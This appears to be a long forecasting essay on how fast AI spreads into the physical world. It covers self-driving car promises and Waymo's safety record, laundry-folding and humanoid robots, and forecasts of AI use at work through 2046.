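Forecasts of AI's effect on overall health are the least firm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, which LEAP's members made in June and July 2026. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would make much difference in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these death rates high. Some thought AI would do more good by making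 poor countries richer.

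## Self-driving cars

In 2004 *The New Division of Labor*, by the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, used driving in traffic as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over. It argued that computers do well at tasks people can describe as rules. Turning left across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows. Six years later Google's cars were driving in city traffic. Executives then made the opposite mistake and promised driverless cars for everyone by about 2020.

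### From desert races to public roads

At first, events seemed to support Levy and Murnane. In March 2004 DARPA, an American military research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry drove just over seven miles. But in October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and in November 2007 six finished a 60-mile course through a mock town in moving traffic. Google began a project in 2009 and revealed in October 2010 that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person at the wheel ready to take over.

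Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down all the rules for a left turn. Engineers got around the problem with laser scanners, detailed maps and software that learned from examples. The forecast gave no date, so how wrong it was depends on which milestone is used. Cars could drive in traffic under supervision by 2010, but the public could not hail one without a driver until 2020, when Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, opened its service in Phoenix.

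### The promises of 2015 to 2019

Self-driving cars improved quickly in races and on the road, which made the remaining work look small. Several people who ran self-driving projects, or companies that depended on them, gave dates by which the work would be finished.

| Who and when | Promise | What existed at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | A Waymo taxi service near Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers |
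| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | Driver assistance that a person had to supervise |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | Ride-hailing cars with no steering wheel by 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Almost none |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Large driverless taxi fleets in dense cities in 2019 | Test cars, with the launch postponed |
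| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 new cars by about 2022, enough for a million rides a day | About 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people expect new technology to spread too fast. He keeps a list of 20 predictions by executives about self-driving cars. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his judgement none of those had come true. He chose the list and judges strictly, but even a lenient judge would count few of them as correct.

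The speakers had little evidence about safety. In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to the statistician Susan Paddock, whom GlobalSpec quotes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and Uber's programme never recovered. In 2023 a car from Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. General Motors suspended the service within weeks and closed it in December 2024.

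### Rare situations

Most driving is easy, and a car can learn it from ordinary miles. The huge variety of rare situations delayed the industry. *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles* (2022) identifies the root cause as the rarity of dangerous events combined with the enormous number of ways driving environments can vary.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of awkward situation, and each occurs once in ten million miles. A car will meet one of them every 10,000 miles, but a developer with 1.3 million miles of experience will have seen only about 12% of the kinds. After 270 million miles, the developer will have seen practically all of them. If there are also kinds that occur once in a billion miles, it will have seen fewer than a quarter of those.

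Brooks encountered one such situation in November 2025. A delivery truck had stopped on his steep San Francisco street with a nine-foot load hanging off the back, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. He stood in front of the car to make it retreat, but it tried twice more before turning around. He thought any human driver would have seen at once what was going on.

Situations that are rare for one car can also hit a whole fleet at once. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars were designed to treat dark traffic lights as stop signs, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Even a million miles of driving would not have revealed this problem if the cars had met dark signals only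 one at a time.

### Why 99.9% is not enough

A car that drives 99.9% of its miles without help needs help once every 1,000 miles, or about once a month for a typical American driver. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that human drivers on city streets have 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 246,000 miles. The car would need help about 246 times over that distance.

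If a self-driving car failed once every 1,000 miles and only one failure in 100 caused a crash, then with nobody ready to step in it would crash ten times per million miles, about two and a half times as often as human drivers do. If every failure caused a crash, the car would have to handle 99.9996% of miles by itself to match human drivers. Each step towards that figure is slower than the one before, because the remaining failures are rarer and take longer to find.

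Showing that a self-driving car is safer than a human driver takes even more driving. If a fleet's true death rate per mile is F, its chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−nF). This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/F, so a developer needs about that many miles without a death to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than F. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death.

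That figure assumes no deaths. If a fleet is 20% safer than people, it should cause 0.8m deaths over a distance in which people would cause m, with random variation of about √(0.8m). The gap of 0.2m becomes statistically clear when it exceeds 1.645 times that variation, which requires m to be about 54. At the 2015 American rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 4.8 billion miles, and even then the test would detect the difference only about half the time.

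Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before releasing them, because the test fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries of driving. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, advised Congress to allow small pilots first, and larger fleets once the pilots had shown good results. Waymo's city-by-city expansion has roughly followed that course. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a difference in safety can be detected much sooner from injury rates than from death rates.

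### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has published an analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages in the analysis.

| Type of crash | Expected from people | Waymo | Difference |
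|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, the setting of Levy and Murnane's left turn, fell by 96%, from an expected 404 to 15. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, probably because a self-driving car can do little to stop an inattentive driver from hitting it from behind.

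Waymo has an interest in these results. The crash reports come from a compulsory federal scheme, so outsiders can check them, but Waymo supplies the mileage and chose how to estimate the human crash rate. The best outside check comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the reports on hundreds of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers.

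For injuries, the two analyses agree closely on the reduction, although their crash rates are far apart.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| IIHS study | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer |

Waymo counts minor injuries that the IIHS left out. It also raises the crash rate for human drivers to account for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Critics could object to any of these choices, but Waymo's cars still have 55% fewer injury crashes in the comparison least favorable to them, which sets Waymo's own crash rate against the IIHS's rate for human drivers.

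The results are less certain for particular cities. The IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes than for human drivers in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, though the Austin result was based on just two crashes. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes it studied were empty, which partly explains the low injury rate. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because it includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

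Evidence on deaths is still limited. At the human rate in the IIHS data, people would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, too few to measure a reduction precisely. The results also do not apply to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate its rivals' crash rates.

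### The freeway suspension

Both analyses cover only ordinary streets, and Waymo's worst trouble in 2026 was on freeways. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways. Three cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles, according to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

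It was the second such halt of the year. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and it recalled almost 3,900 cars over the construction-zone problem, according to a related headline in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The fault came back despite the corrections. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports two recalls by the end of November, one of which still had no fix.

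Waymo says nobody was hurt in the incidents behind the November order, and its cars kept running on city streets. The repeated failure is still a bad sign for expansion, because construction zones are common and a car that can't determine how to proceed on a freeway cannot safely stop in its lane and wait for advice.

### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front seat of each. In October, Musk said it would have 500 cars there by the end of the year, but in November he lowered that forecast to double the existing number. In the summer of 2026, Brooks wrote that all of Tesla's driverless taxis still had a person inside or following in another car. But Tesla relies mainly on cameras and has already sold millions of cars that carry them. If its software could drive unsupervised, Tesla could expand much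 faster than Waymo.

Baidu's Apollo Go, the largest operator in China, reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, a level Waymo had reached that April. Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller fleets in Chinese cities and have expanded to the Gulf. The American safety studies do not cover any of the Chinese operators.

### The forecast for 2030

LEAP's median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. For that 74-fold rise, the share would have to double about every 12 months for six years. The superforecaster Dan Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that he expected a similar share in 2030, but a much lower one in 2027.

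| Forecaster | 2027 | 2030 | Doubling time to 2027 | Doubling time from 2027 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 7.3% | 20% | 8 months | 25 months |
| Mayland | 2.2% | 17.3% | 12 months | 12 months |

Mayland thought the experts had allowed too little time for regulation and for the physical work of expanding into each new city. Events have so far supported him. Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* extrapolated that trend to a million a week by early 2026. But Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) put the figure at just over half a million in November 2026, so the latest doubling took about 19 months.

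Progress looks better when measured by mileage, though that has also levelled off. Going by Waymo's published totals, its cars drove about 31 million driverless miles in the third quarter of 2025, 43 million in the fourth, 50 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 51 million in the second.

Waymo gave about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024, when driverless cars made 0.27% of ride-hailing trips. If the total number of trips has changed little, half a million rides a week is about 0.9%. Reaching 7.3% by the end of 2027 would take an eightfold rise in 13 months, which looks out of reach. The share in 2030 depends heavily on which growth rate continues.

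| Growth from 0.9% in November 2026 | Share at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 12 months, as LEAP's forecast implies | 15% |
| Doubling every 14 months, the average since late 2024 | 10% |
| Doubling every 19 months, the average since April 2025 | 5% |

A share of 5 to 10% therefore looks more likely than 20%, though a breakthrough by Tesla could push the share above 10% and a serious accident could keep it below 5%.

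### Brooks's case that scaling is slow

Brooks thinks people confuse the speed of research with the speed of deployment. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987, and rode in one of Google's cars in 2012. In 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars, a tiny fraction of the cars in America. He says even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer because companies also have to build supply chains, depots and customer support.

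He describes SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as an exceptional case of sustained growth in a complex technology, with launches growing by 38% a year for eight years. LEAP's forecast requires driverless rides to grow by about 105% a year for six years. If they grew by 38% a year instead, their share would rise from 0.9% today to only about 3% by the end of 2030.

Waymo has already grown much faster than that, and factory capacity is unlikely to stop it. If each car made as many trips as it does now, serving 20% of the American market would take roughly 90,000 cars, and American factories build more vehicles than that in a week. Permits, depots and support staff are more likely limits. Brooks regards support staff as the decisive one, since a driverless taxi saves little money if people must keep rescuing it. He believes Waymo's cars need remote advice every few miles, but Waymo doesn't publish the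 figure.

His forecasts with specific dates have a mixed record. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He does not count it, because people still help the cars remotely. But passengers can use it every day without a driver, so his date for deployment was about eight years too late.

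Brooks has done better on the speed of expansion. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Waymo served five at the end of 2025 and 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That is faster than the doubling Brooks expected for 2026, but the number would still have to more than triple in 2027 to prove him wrong.

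### Trucks, private cars and cities into the 2040s

The 2016 ESPAI panel expected AI to drive a truck better than a person by 2027. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. The forecast may turn out about right for fixed freeway routes and too early for everything else truckers do.

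Trucking companies have a strong reason to automate, since American rules limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel a day and a driverless truck could run almost continuously. They also need approval for relatively few routes. By the early 2040s, driverless trucks will probably carry much of the freight on long freeway routes in good climates, with people driving the city stretches. Waymo's trouble with construction zones suggests this may happen later, because a loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car.

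Private cars will change more slowly. A taxi company can keep its fleet in mapped areas, clean the sensors every night and pay for remote help, but a family expects its car to work anywhere. Americans own about 290 million cars and light trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year. Even if every new one could drive itself from 2036 onwards, only a little over half of the vehicles on the road in 2046 could. Many buyers will probably prefer something cheaper, so the actual share is likely to be well below half.

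Shared driverless cars could matter more to people who cannot drive. Kalra cited estimates that they would cost 30 to 90% less per mile than owning an ordinary car or taking taxis. She also expected 74 million Americans to be 65 or older by 2030. But small towns have too few passengers to support many taxis, driverless or not, so older people there may wait longest for the service.

Driverless taxis will probably be ordinary in most large American and Chinese cities by the mid-2040s, though human drivers will still share the streets with them almost everywhere. Brooks predicted in 2018 that a major city would reserve a sizeable area for driverless cars by 2031, but he now thinks that forecast is in grave danger of being wrong because hardly any city has considered it. Cities may well restrict driverless taxis before they reserve areas for them, since cheap rides and empty cars driving to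 their next passenger could add to traffic.

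## Robots in homes and factories

A robot that folds laundry has to grip cloth that changes shape whenever it moves, while a self-driving car mostly has to avoid touching things. AI researchers expected machines to master laundry much sooner than they have. In 2016 the ESPAI panel thought AI would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker by about 2022. The 2022 panel's earliest date for any task was 2024, so its forecast for laundry was at least two years later. The 2023 panel still expected AI to reach this level within ten years.

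### The best laundry robots

The strongest recent result comes from a French industrial laundry. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that a robot from the start-up Gobano spent an 18-hour shift picking white towels out of a heap and folding them. According to the company, it succeeded 99.5% of the time and worked 68% as fast as a person. At that speed, the robot does about 12 hours of human work in 18 hours, more than a person does in an eight-hour shift.

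The American company DYNA Robotics had earlier run a robot for 24 hours without human help. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reports that the robot folded about 850 napkins at roughly 60% of human speed, with a 99.4% success rate. That is one napkin every 100 seconds, so the 60% figure is right only if a person takes a full minute to fold one. DYNA's commercial record is better evidence. Its robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten businesses in three months, and 99% were acceptable.

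Clothes are much harder for robots to fold than towels. The company Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot takes about five times as long as a person on simple items, at least ten times as long on jeans, and twenty times as long on a T-shirt that is inside out. At 95% per item, a robot would finish a 30-item load without a failure about one time in five.

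No robot had publicly met the ESPAI milestone by early December 2026, so the 2016 forecast was more than four years too early. Several companies have spent years trying to sell laundry robots, and they seem to have little reason to hide one that worked at full human speed. The milestone could in principle still have passed unnoticed, because it depends only on what a leading lab could build. The 2023 panel's forecast may still turn out right.

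### What robot videos leave out

Companies often speed up videos of their robots, sometimes tenfold. One exception is an uncut, hour-long video of a humanoid robot from the company Figure sorting parcels on a conveyor belt. The robot was about 95% accurate and worked at a quarter of a typical worker's speed.

Slowness matters less at home, where a robot can work while its owner is out. Unfamiliar surroundings are a bigger problem. Physical Intelligence has shown a robot unlocking a door with a key, but the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so the company had probably trained it on that lock. Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that a skill carries over to new objects or places without evidence that it does. There is some evidence for laundry, as one of Physical Intelligence's models folded 50 items it had never handled, in a home that was new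 to it.

A person may also be steering the robot. DeGeurin notes that Neo, a home humanoid from 1X, can attempt laundry and other chores while someone in a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely. Neo costs $20,000, or $499 a month. If remote workers cost $10 an hour, the monthly fee would pay for about 50 hours of their time, with nothing left to cover the cost of the robot.

Cheaper home robots are arriving, but their makers have little experience in real homes. PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) reports that Weave Robotics began taking orders in July for a wheeled robot that sorts laundry and makes beds. Weave's first product, a stationary laundry folder, had by then logged just over 2,000 hours with customers, a total that one machine running nonstop would reach in under three months.

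### Moravec's observation

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that evolution has refined sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so people use these abilities without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult because people are not very good at it. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, when no robot could fold a mixed load of laundry as fast as a person.

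Robots now move around far better than they handle objects. According to Rivière and Denain, a robot crossing a room can be 10 cm off course without harm, but one reaching for a glass cannot. Moving around also involves no contact forces, and skills learned in simulation transfer to it more reliably than to handling objects.

Language is another awkward case, since talking comes easily to people and machines learned it long before they learned to fold shirts. That suggests a second explanation: people have written down trillions of words but have hardly ever recorded how their fingers move. If robots struggle with manual skills because those skills are so complex, progress will probably stay slow, but if the main obstacle is missing data, robots could improve quickly once companies collect enough.

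### How engineers train robots

Training usually starts with a person remotely steering a robot through a task. The robot records its camera images and joint movements, and engineers use these recordings to train a neural network to predict the operator's next movement. Anthropic describes the resulting vision-language-action model as turning camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements.

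A robot that learns by copying skilled operators has few examples of bad mistakes, because the operators rarely make them. A small slip can therefore put the robot in a position that none of its examples cover, and it may then slip further. This is why Gobano stresses its robot's ability to notice an error and correct it.

Most leading companies now train a model on varied data before adapting it to a particular task. The Toyota Research Institute compared this approach with single-task models in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, and the broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly every task. Adapting such a model can take little data. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of examples for most tasks in a set of difficult challenges, though its robots succeeded only about half the time.

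Extra examples of one task do not always compensate for messier conditions. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe in an easy setup. The robot succeeded 70% of the time. In a messier setup, it succeeded only 40% of the time, even with 3,000 demonstrations.

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* compares the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) used to train large language models with the roughly one million episodes in the largest robot datasets. Each episode records a whole attempt at a task, so it contains much more information than a token. But if the average episode lasts 30 seconds, a million of them add up to less than a year of experience.

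Video of people doing chores is plentiful, and 1X derives its robots' movements from a model trained to generate video. However, video does not record how hard a hand grips or when cloth begins to slip. Simulation is cheap and lets a robot fail safely, but Stanford University warns that simulators often fail to reproduce the unpredictability of the real world and need a lot of real data to correct them.

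Better touch sensors would help with some of these problems but may not be essential. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key without measuring force. Denain and Rivière (2026) note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that software has often made up for simple hardware.

The shortage of data could also end abruptly. Ten thousand working robots would record a million 30-second episodes in less than an hour. This is probably the best argument for expecting sudden progress, although those robots would mostly record tasks they could already do.

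Progress in language models has so far helped robots more with planning than with handling objects. Anthropic tested language models as supervisors of a trained robot arm. With early models, the arm lost most of its performance. The best current models still made it slightly worse at tasks it could do alone, but helped it with tasks it couldn't do alone.

Results in robotics are also harder to check than those in mathematics and programming, where easy checking sped up progress. Each real attempt takes time, and someone has to put the objects back afterwards. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a post on the robotics blog itcanthink, explains that this makes shared tests expensive and that teams had begun to game one of the few that exist. Forecasters therefore have much less of a trend to extend than they do for software.

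### What robots could do in early 2026

Rivière and Denain rated the best autonomous robot they could find for each of 14 tasks, whatever its shape. They left out robots that follow a fixed script or depend on remote control. Their ratings for most of the tasks are below.

| Rating in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In regular commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting things underwater |
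| In limited real-world use | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Works in the lab | Sorting parcels; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Works in the lab with serious limits | Cleaning a kitchen; watering plants; taking out the rubbish; connecting cables inside a computer |
| Only fragments shown | Cooking simple meals; assembling flat-pack furniture |

The laundry rating allowed a robot to be ten times slower than a person, so it was a much easier standard than ESPAI's. Cooking ranked low partly because the robot had to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. No robot had tried that. None had made a salad, and only specialised kitchen machines had made a pasta dish.

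Robots can do some kitchen chores, but none has cleaned a whole kitchen. Figure's robot can load plates into a dishwasher, add detergent and start it, but it has not shown that it can handle forks. Physical Intelligence's robots can wipe surfaces and scrub a greasy pan. If cleaning a kitchen takes 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it will finish without an error only 36% of the time.

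### Robots at work

Factories have used robots for decades, and recent advances in AI have not yet led them to buy many more. Deloitte puts sales of new industrial robots at about 500,000 a year, roughly level since 2021. Most of these machines repeat a fixed movement, such as welding the same joint on every car, and would gain little from being able to adapt.

Robots are further along in warehouses. Amazon has more than a million, most of which have limited autonomy. One of the more capable, Vulcan, picks items from shelves at close to human speed and can adjust its grip for a bag of sweets, but it works in an area that people stay out of. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes, apparently faster than people do, but a worker has to bring it to the right container. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time. Engineers can arrange a warehouse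 to suit a robot, which few families would do with their home.

Humanoids have done very little paid work so far. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. The robot maker Figure says it has had robots with a paying customer since December 2024, according to The Robot Report's *2026 State of the Robotics Industry Report*. Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit has moved more than 100,000 storage bins for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*. A person moving three bins a minute could move as many in about 14 working weeks.

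Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months. Bank of America expects shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). The scarcest parts are precision gears for the joints, and the current supply is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think gear makers could support 1.5 to 3 million a year by 2030 on current plans, so parts alone should not keep shipments below the bank's forecast, though a lack of useful work for the robots might.

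### Brooks and the optimists

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose forecasts about driverless cars were partly too pessimistic, is even more pessimistic about robot hands. In 2025 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in real use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", and he repeats the forecast in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). He also thinks walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers find new kinds of mechanism.

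| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030; by 2040, he hopes |
| Brooks | Affordable robot that can get around almost any American home | Not before 2035 |
| Metaculus users | General-purpose robot under $20,000 that can learn tasks from video | 74% before 2030 |
| Bank of America | 1.2 million humanoids shipped in a year | 2030 |
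| ESPAI panel of 2023 | AI able to wire a new house | 50% by 2040 |

The 74% comes from 112 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new*, as of July 2026. It conflicts with Brooks less than it seems to, because a cheap robot that copies simple chores from video, slowly and clumsily, could resolve the question as a yes and still leave Brooks right. The price condition is easy to meet, since Weave's robot costs $7,999 and Unitree's G1 humanoid $13,500. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes a $1,688 robot that owners can train themselves. The remaining doubt is about what counts as "general-purpose" and as learning from video, and the forecasters list these unclear criteria as a reason to expect a yes.

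Brooks knows home robots well, having co-founded a company that has sold 55 million cleaning robots. He complains that humanoid companies film in "homes" with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. He also has a stake in the argument, because his present company makes wheeled robots for warehouses and factories. His "not before" dates are hard to get wrong. In 2018 he predicted that no robot would carry parcels from a van into a house before 2028, and he has already marked this as correct, but it would be equally correct whether he expected such a robot in 2029 or never.

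Professional forecasters are also divided. In comments on Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, which asks how employment in those jobs will change, one forecaster calls humanoids experimental because they are slow, expensive and clumsy, while another expects them to affect jobs soon. In the same comments, Yann Rivière, who co-wrote both Epoch AI reviews, points out that eliminating seven million jobs would take a lot of robots. A robot working at half human speed for 20 hours a day does the work of 1.25 people on eight-hour shifts, so replacing seven million workers would take 5.6 million robots. Making that many would take nearly five years at the rate Bank of America expects for 2030.

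The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP surveyed its panel about robotics in a wave before its spring 2026 survey. The panel's much-quoted median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence comes from the spring survey and does not forecast progress in robotics, because the question covered only occupations that are mainly non-physical.

### What would count as proof

Brooks wants a demonstration that works "again and again" in an ordinary cluttered home, with people in it and nobody helping the robot remotely. He says no robot has yet met that standard for helping an old person out of bed, washing them or taking them to the toilet.

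Some in the industry would judge robots by sales. In *Bodies, Brains and the Real World*, Shimel (2026) proposes testing whether customers repeatedly pay for useful work done with no hidden human. Gobano and DYNA may be close to passing this test for towels. Sales alone would not convince Brooks, since people also buy robots out of curiosity, but repeat orders from a laundry that could hire workers instead are hard to dismiss. The Metaculus forecasters have an easier standard to meet. They could be right based on a product's price and what it can learn, even if few people found it useful.

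A fair test of laundry folding would send robots to homes their makers had never seen, give them ordinary mixed loads and record every remote intervention. The robots would have to fold about 300 loads in a row without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that they fail less than once in 100 loads. Thirty homes doing two loads a week would produce that many in five weeks. A company confident in its robot could easily afford such a trial, so the lack of one is some evidence that the robots aren't ready.

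### Which tasks come first and last

Where a robot works will probably matter more than the movements it has to make. Stanford University reproduces a chart, adapted from one by Agility Robotics, that ranks jobs for humanoids by the dexterity and safety they require. Sorting, inspection and simple assembly come first, in places where robots deal only with objects and machines. Jobs alongside trained workers come next. Hotel work, care of the elderly and housework come last, because they put robots among untrained people in places that keep changing.

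By the early 2030s, robots should routinely fold towels in commercial laundries, sort parcels and unload boxes. Wheeled bases and fixed arms will probably do most of this work, since legs add cost and a risk of falling without helping much on a flat floor.

Robots that fold clothes and tidy rooms at home could follow in the 2030s. Rivière and Denain think many people would pay about $20,000 for a robot that did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability. An American who now pays a cleaner $175 a week would recover the price in a little over two years. Most households don't have a weekly cleaner, so prices would have to fall much further for such robots to become common. Robot vacuums went on sale in the early 2000s and took about two decades to reach sales of tens of millions a year.

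Cooking from whatever is in the fridge will come later, as will wiring and plumbing in old buildings, where every job is different and mistakes can cause a fire or a flood. The ESPAI panel's date of 2040 for wiring a new house is plausible for a demonstration, but it would leave electricians only six years to adopt the machines by 2046, and old houses are harder to wire than new ones.

Physical care of frail people is likely to be the last job robots take on, because dropping one in 200 is acceptable with towels but not with patients. The industry body IFR says humanoids will need certified safety standards and clear rules on who is liable for harm, and regulators will rightly ask for more evidence for a robot that lifts people than for one that lifts boxes. Machines that help a carer with lifting could be common by 2046. A robot that can get someone out of bed, wash them and dress them on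 its own probably won't be, although ageing countries will need it more than any other robot on the list.

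## Forecasts to 2046 for other uses of AI

Office work, research and conversation don't require robots, so AI can spread through them about as fast as people choose to use it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) reports experts' 2025 forecasts of how much Americans would use AI at work and for companionship, and of how many scientific papers would mention it. The figures below are medians, with ranges covering the middle half of the experts. A dash means that LEAP did not ask.

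| Measure | Starting level | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 | Middle half, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% (November 2024) | 8% | 18% | – | 9–30% |
| US adults using AI for companionship daily | 6% (July 2025) | 10% | 15% | 30% | 11–25% |
| Physics papers that mention AI methods in the abstract | About 3% (2022) | – | 25% | – | 15–50% |
| The same for materials science | About 3% (2022) | – | 30% | – | 15–60% |
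| The same for medicine | About 3% (2022) | – | 30% | – | 20–50% |

### Work

The figure for work hours comes from a national survey in which workers report how much they use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. LEAP's panellists saw a starting level of 2% from an early version of the study, but its economists later revised that figure to 4.1%. The panellists' median forecast of 18% was nine times the level they saw but only about four times the revised one. Those who made their forecasts by multiplying the starting level would probably have given higher ones if they had seen the revised figure.

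The forecast still looks reasonable. The share was above the experts' median forecast for 2025, and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts it at 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. It will reach about 13% at the end of 2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or nearly 24% if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

Reaching 18% would require people to use AI for much more of their day. In 2026, 39.2% of employed adults used it for work in a given week, up from 28.2% in 2024. Dividing the assisted hours among these users gives an average of about 16% of each user's working hours, barely more than in 2024. At that rate, the national figure could not reach 18% even if every worker used AI. If 60% of workers used it, they would have to use it for an average of 30% of their hours. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *What Work Does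 Generative AI Do?* (2026) also describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using it.

Workers say AI saves them 2.2% of all working hours, or about 21 minutes for each hour they use it. These estimates may be unreliable, because programmers in METR's trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

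The measure will also become harder to interpret as AI improves. One LEAP panellist asked whether a legal brief that once took five hours and that AI writes in 30 minutes should count as five hours of assisted work or half an hour. If AI takes over a whole job, there are no human hours left to assist. A low figure in the 2040s could therefore mean either that AI does little of the work or that it does nearly all of it.

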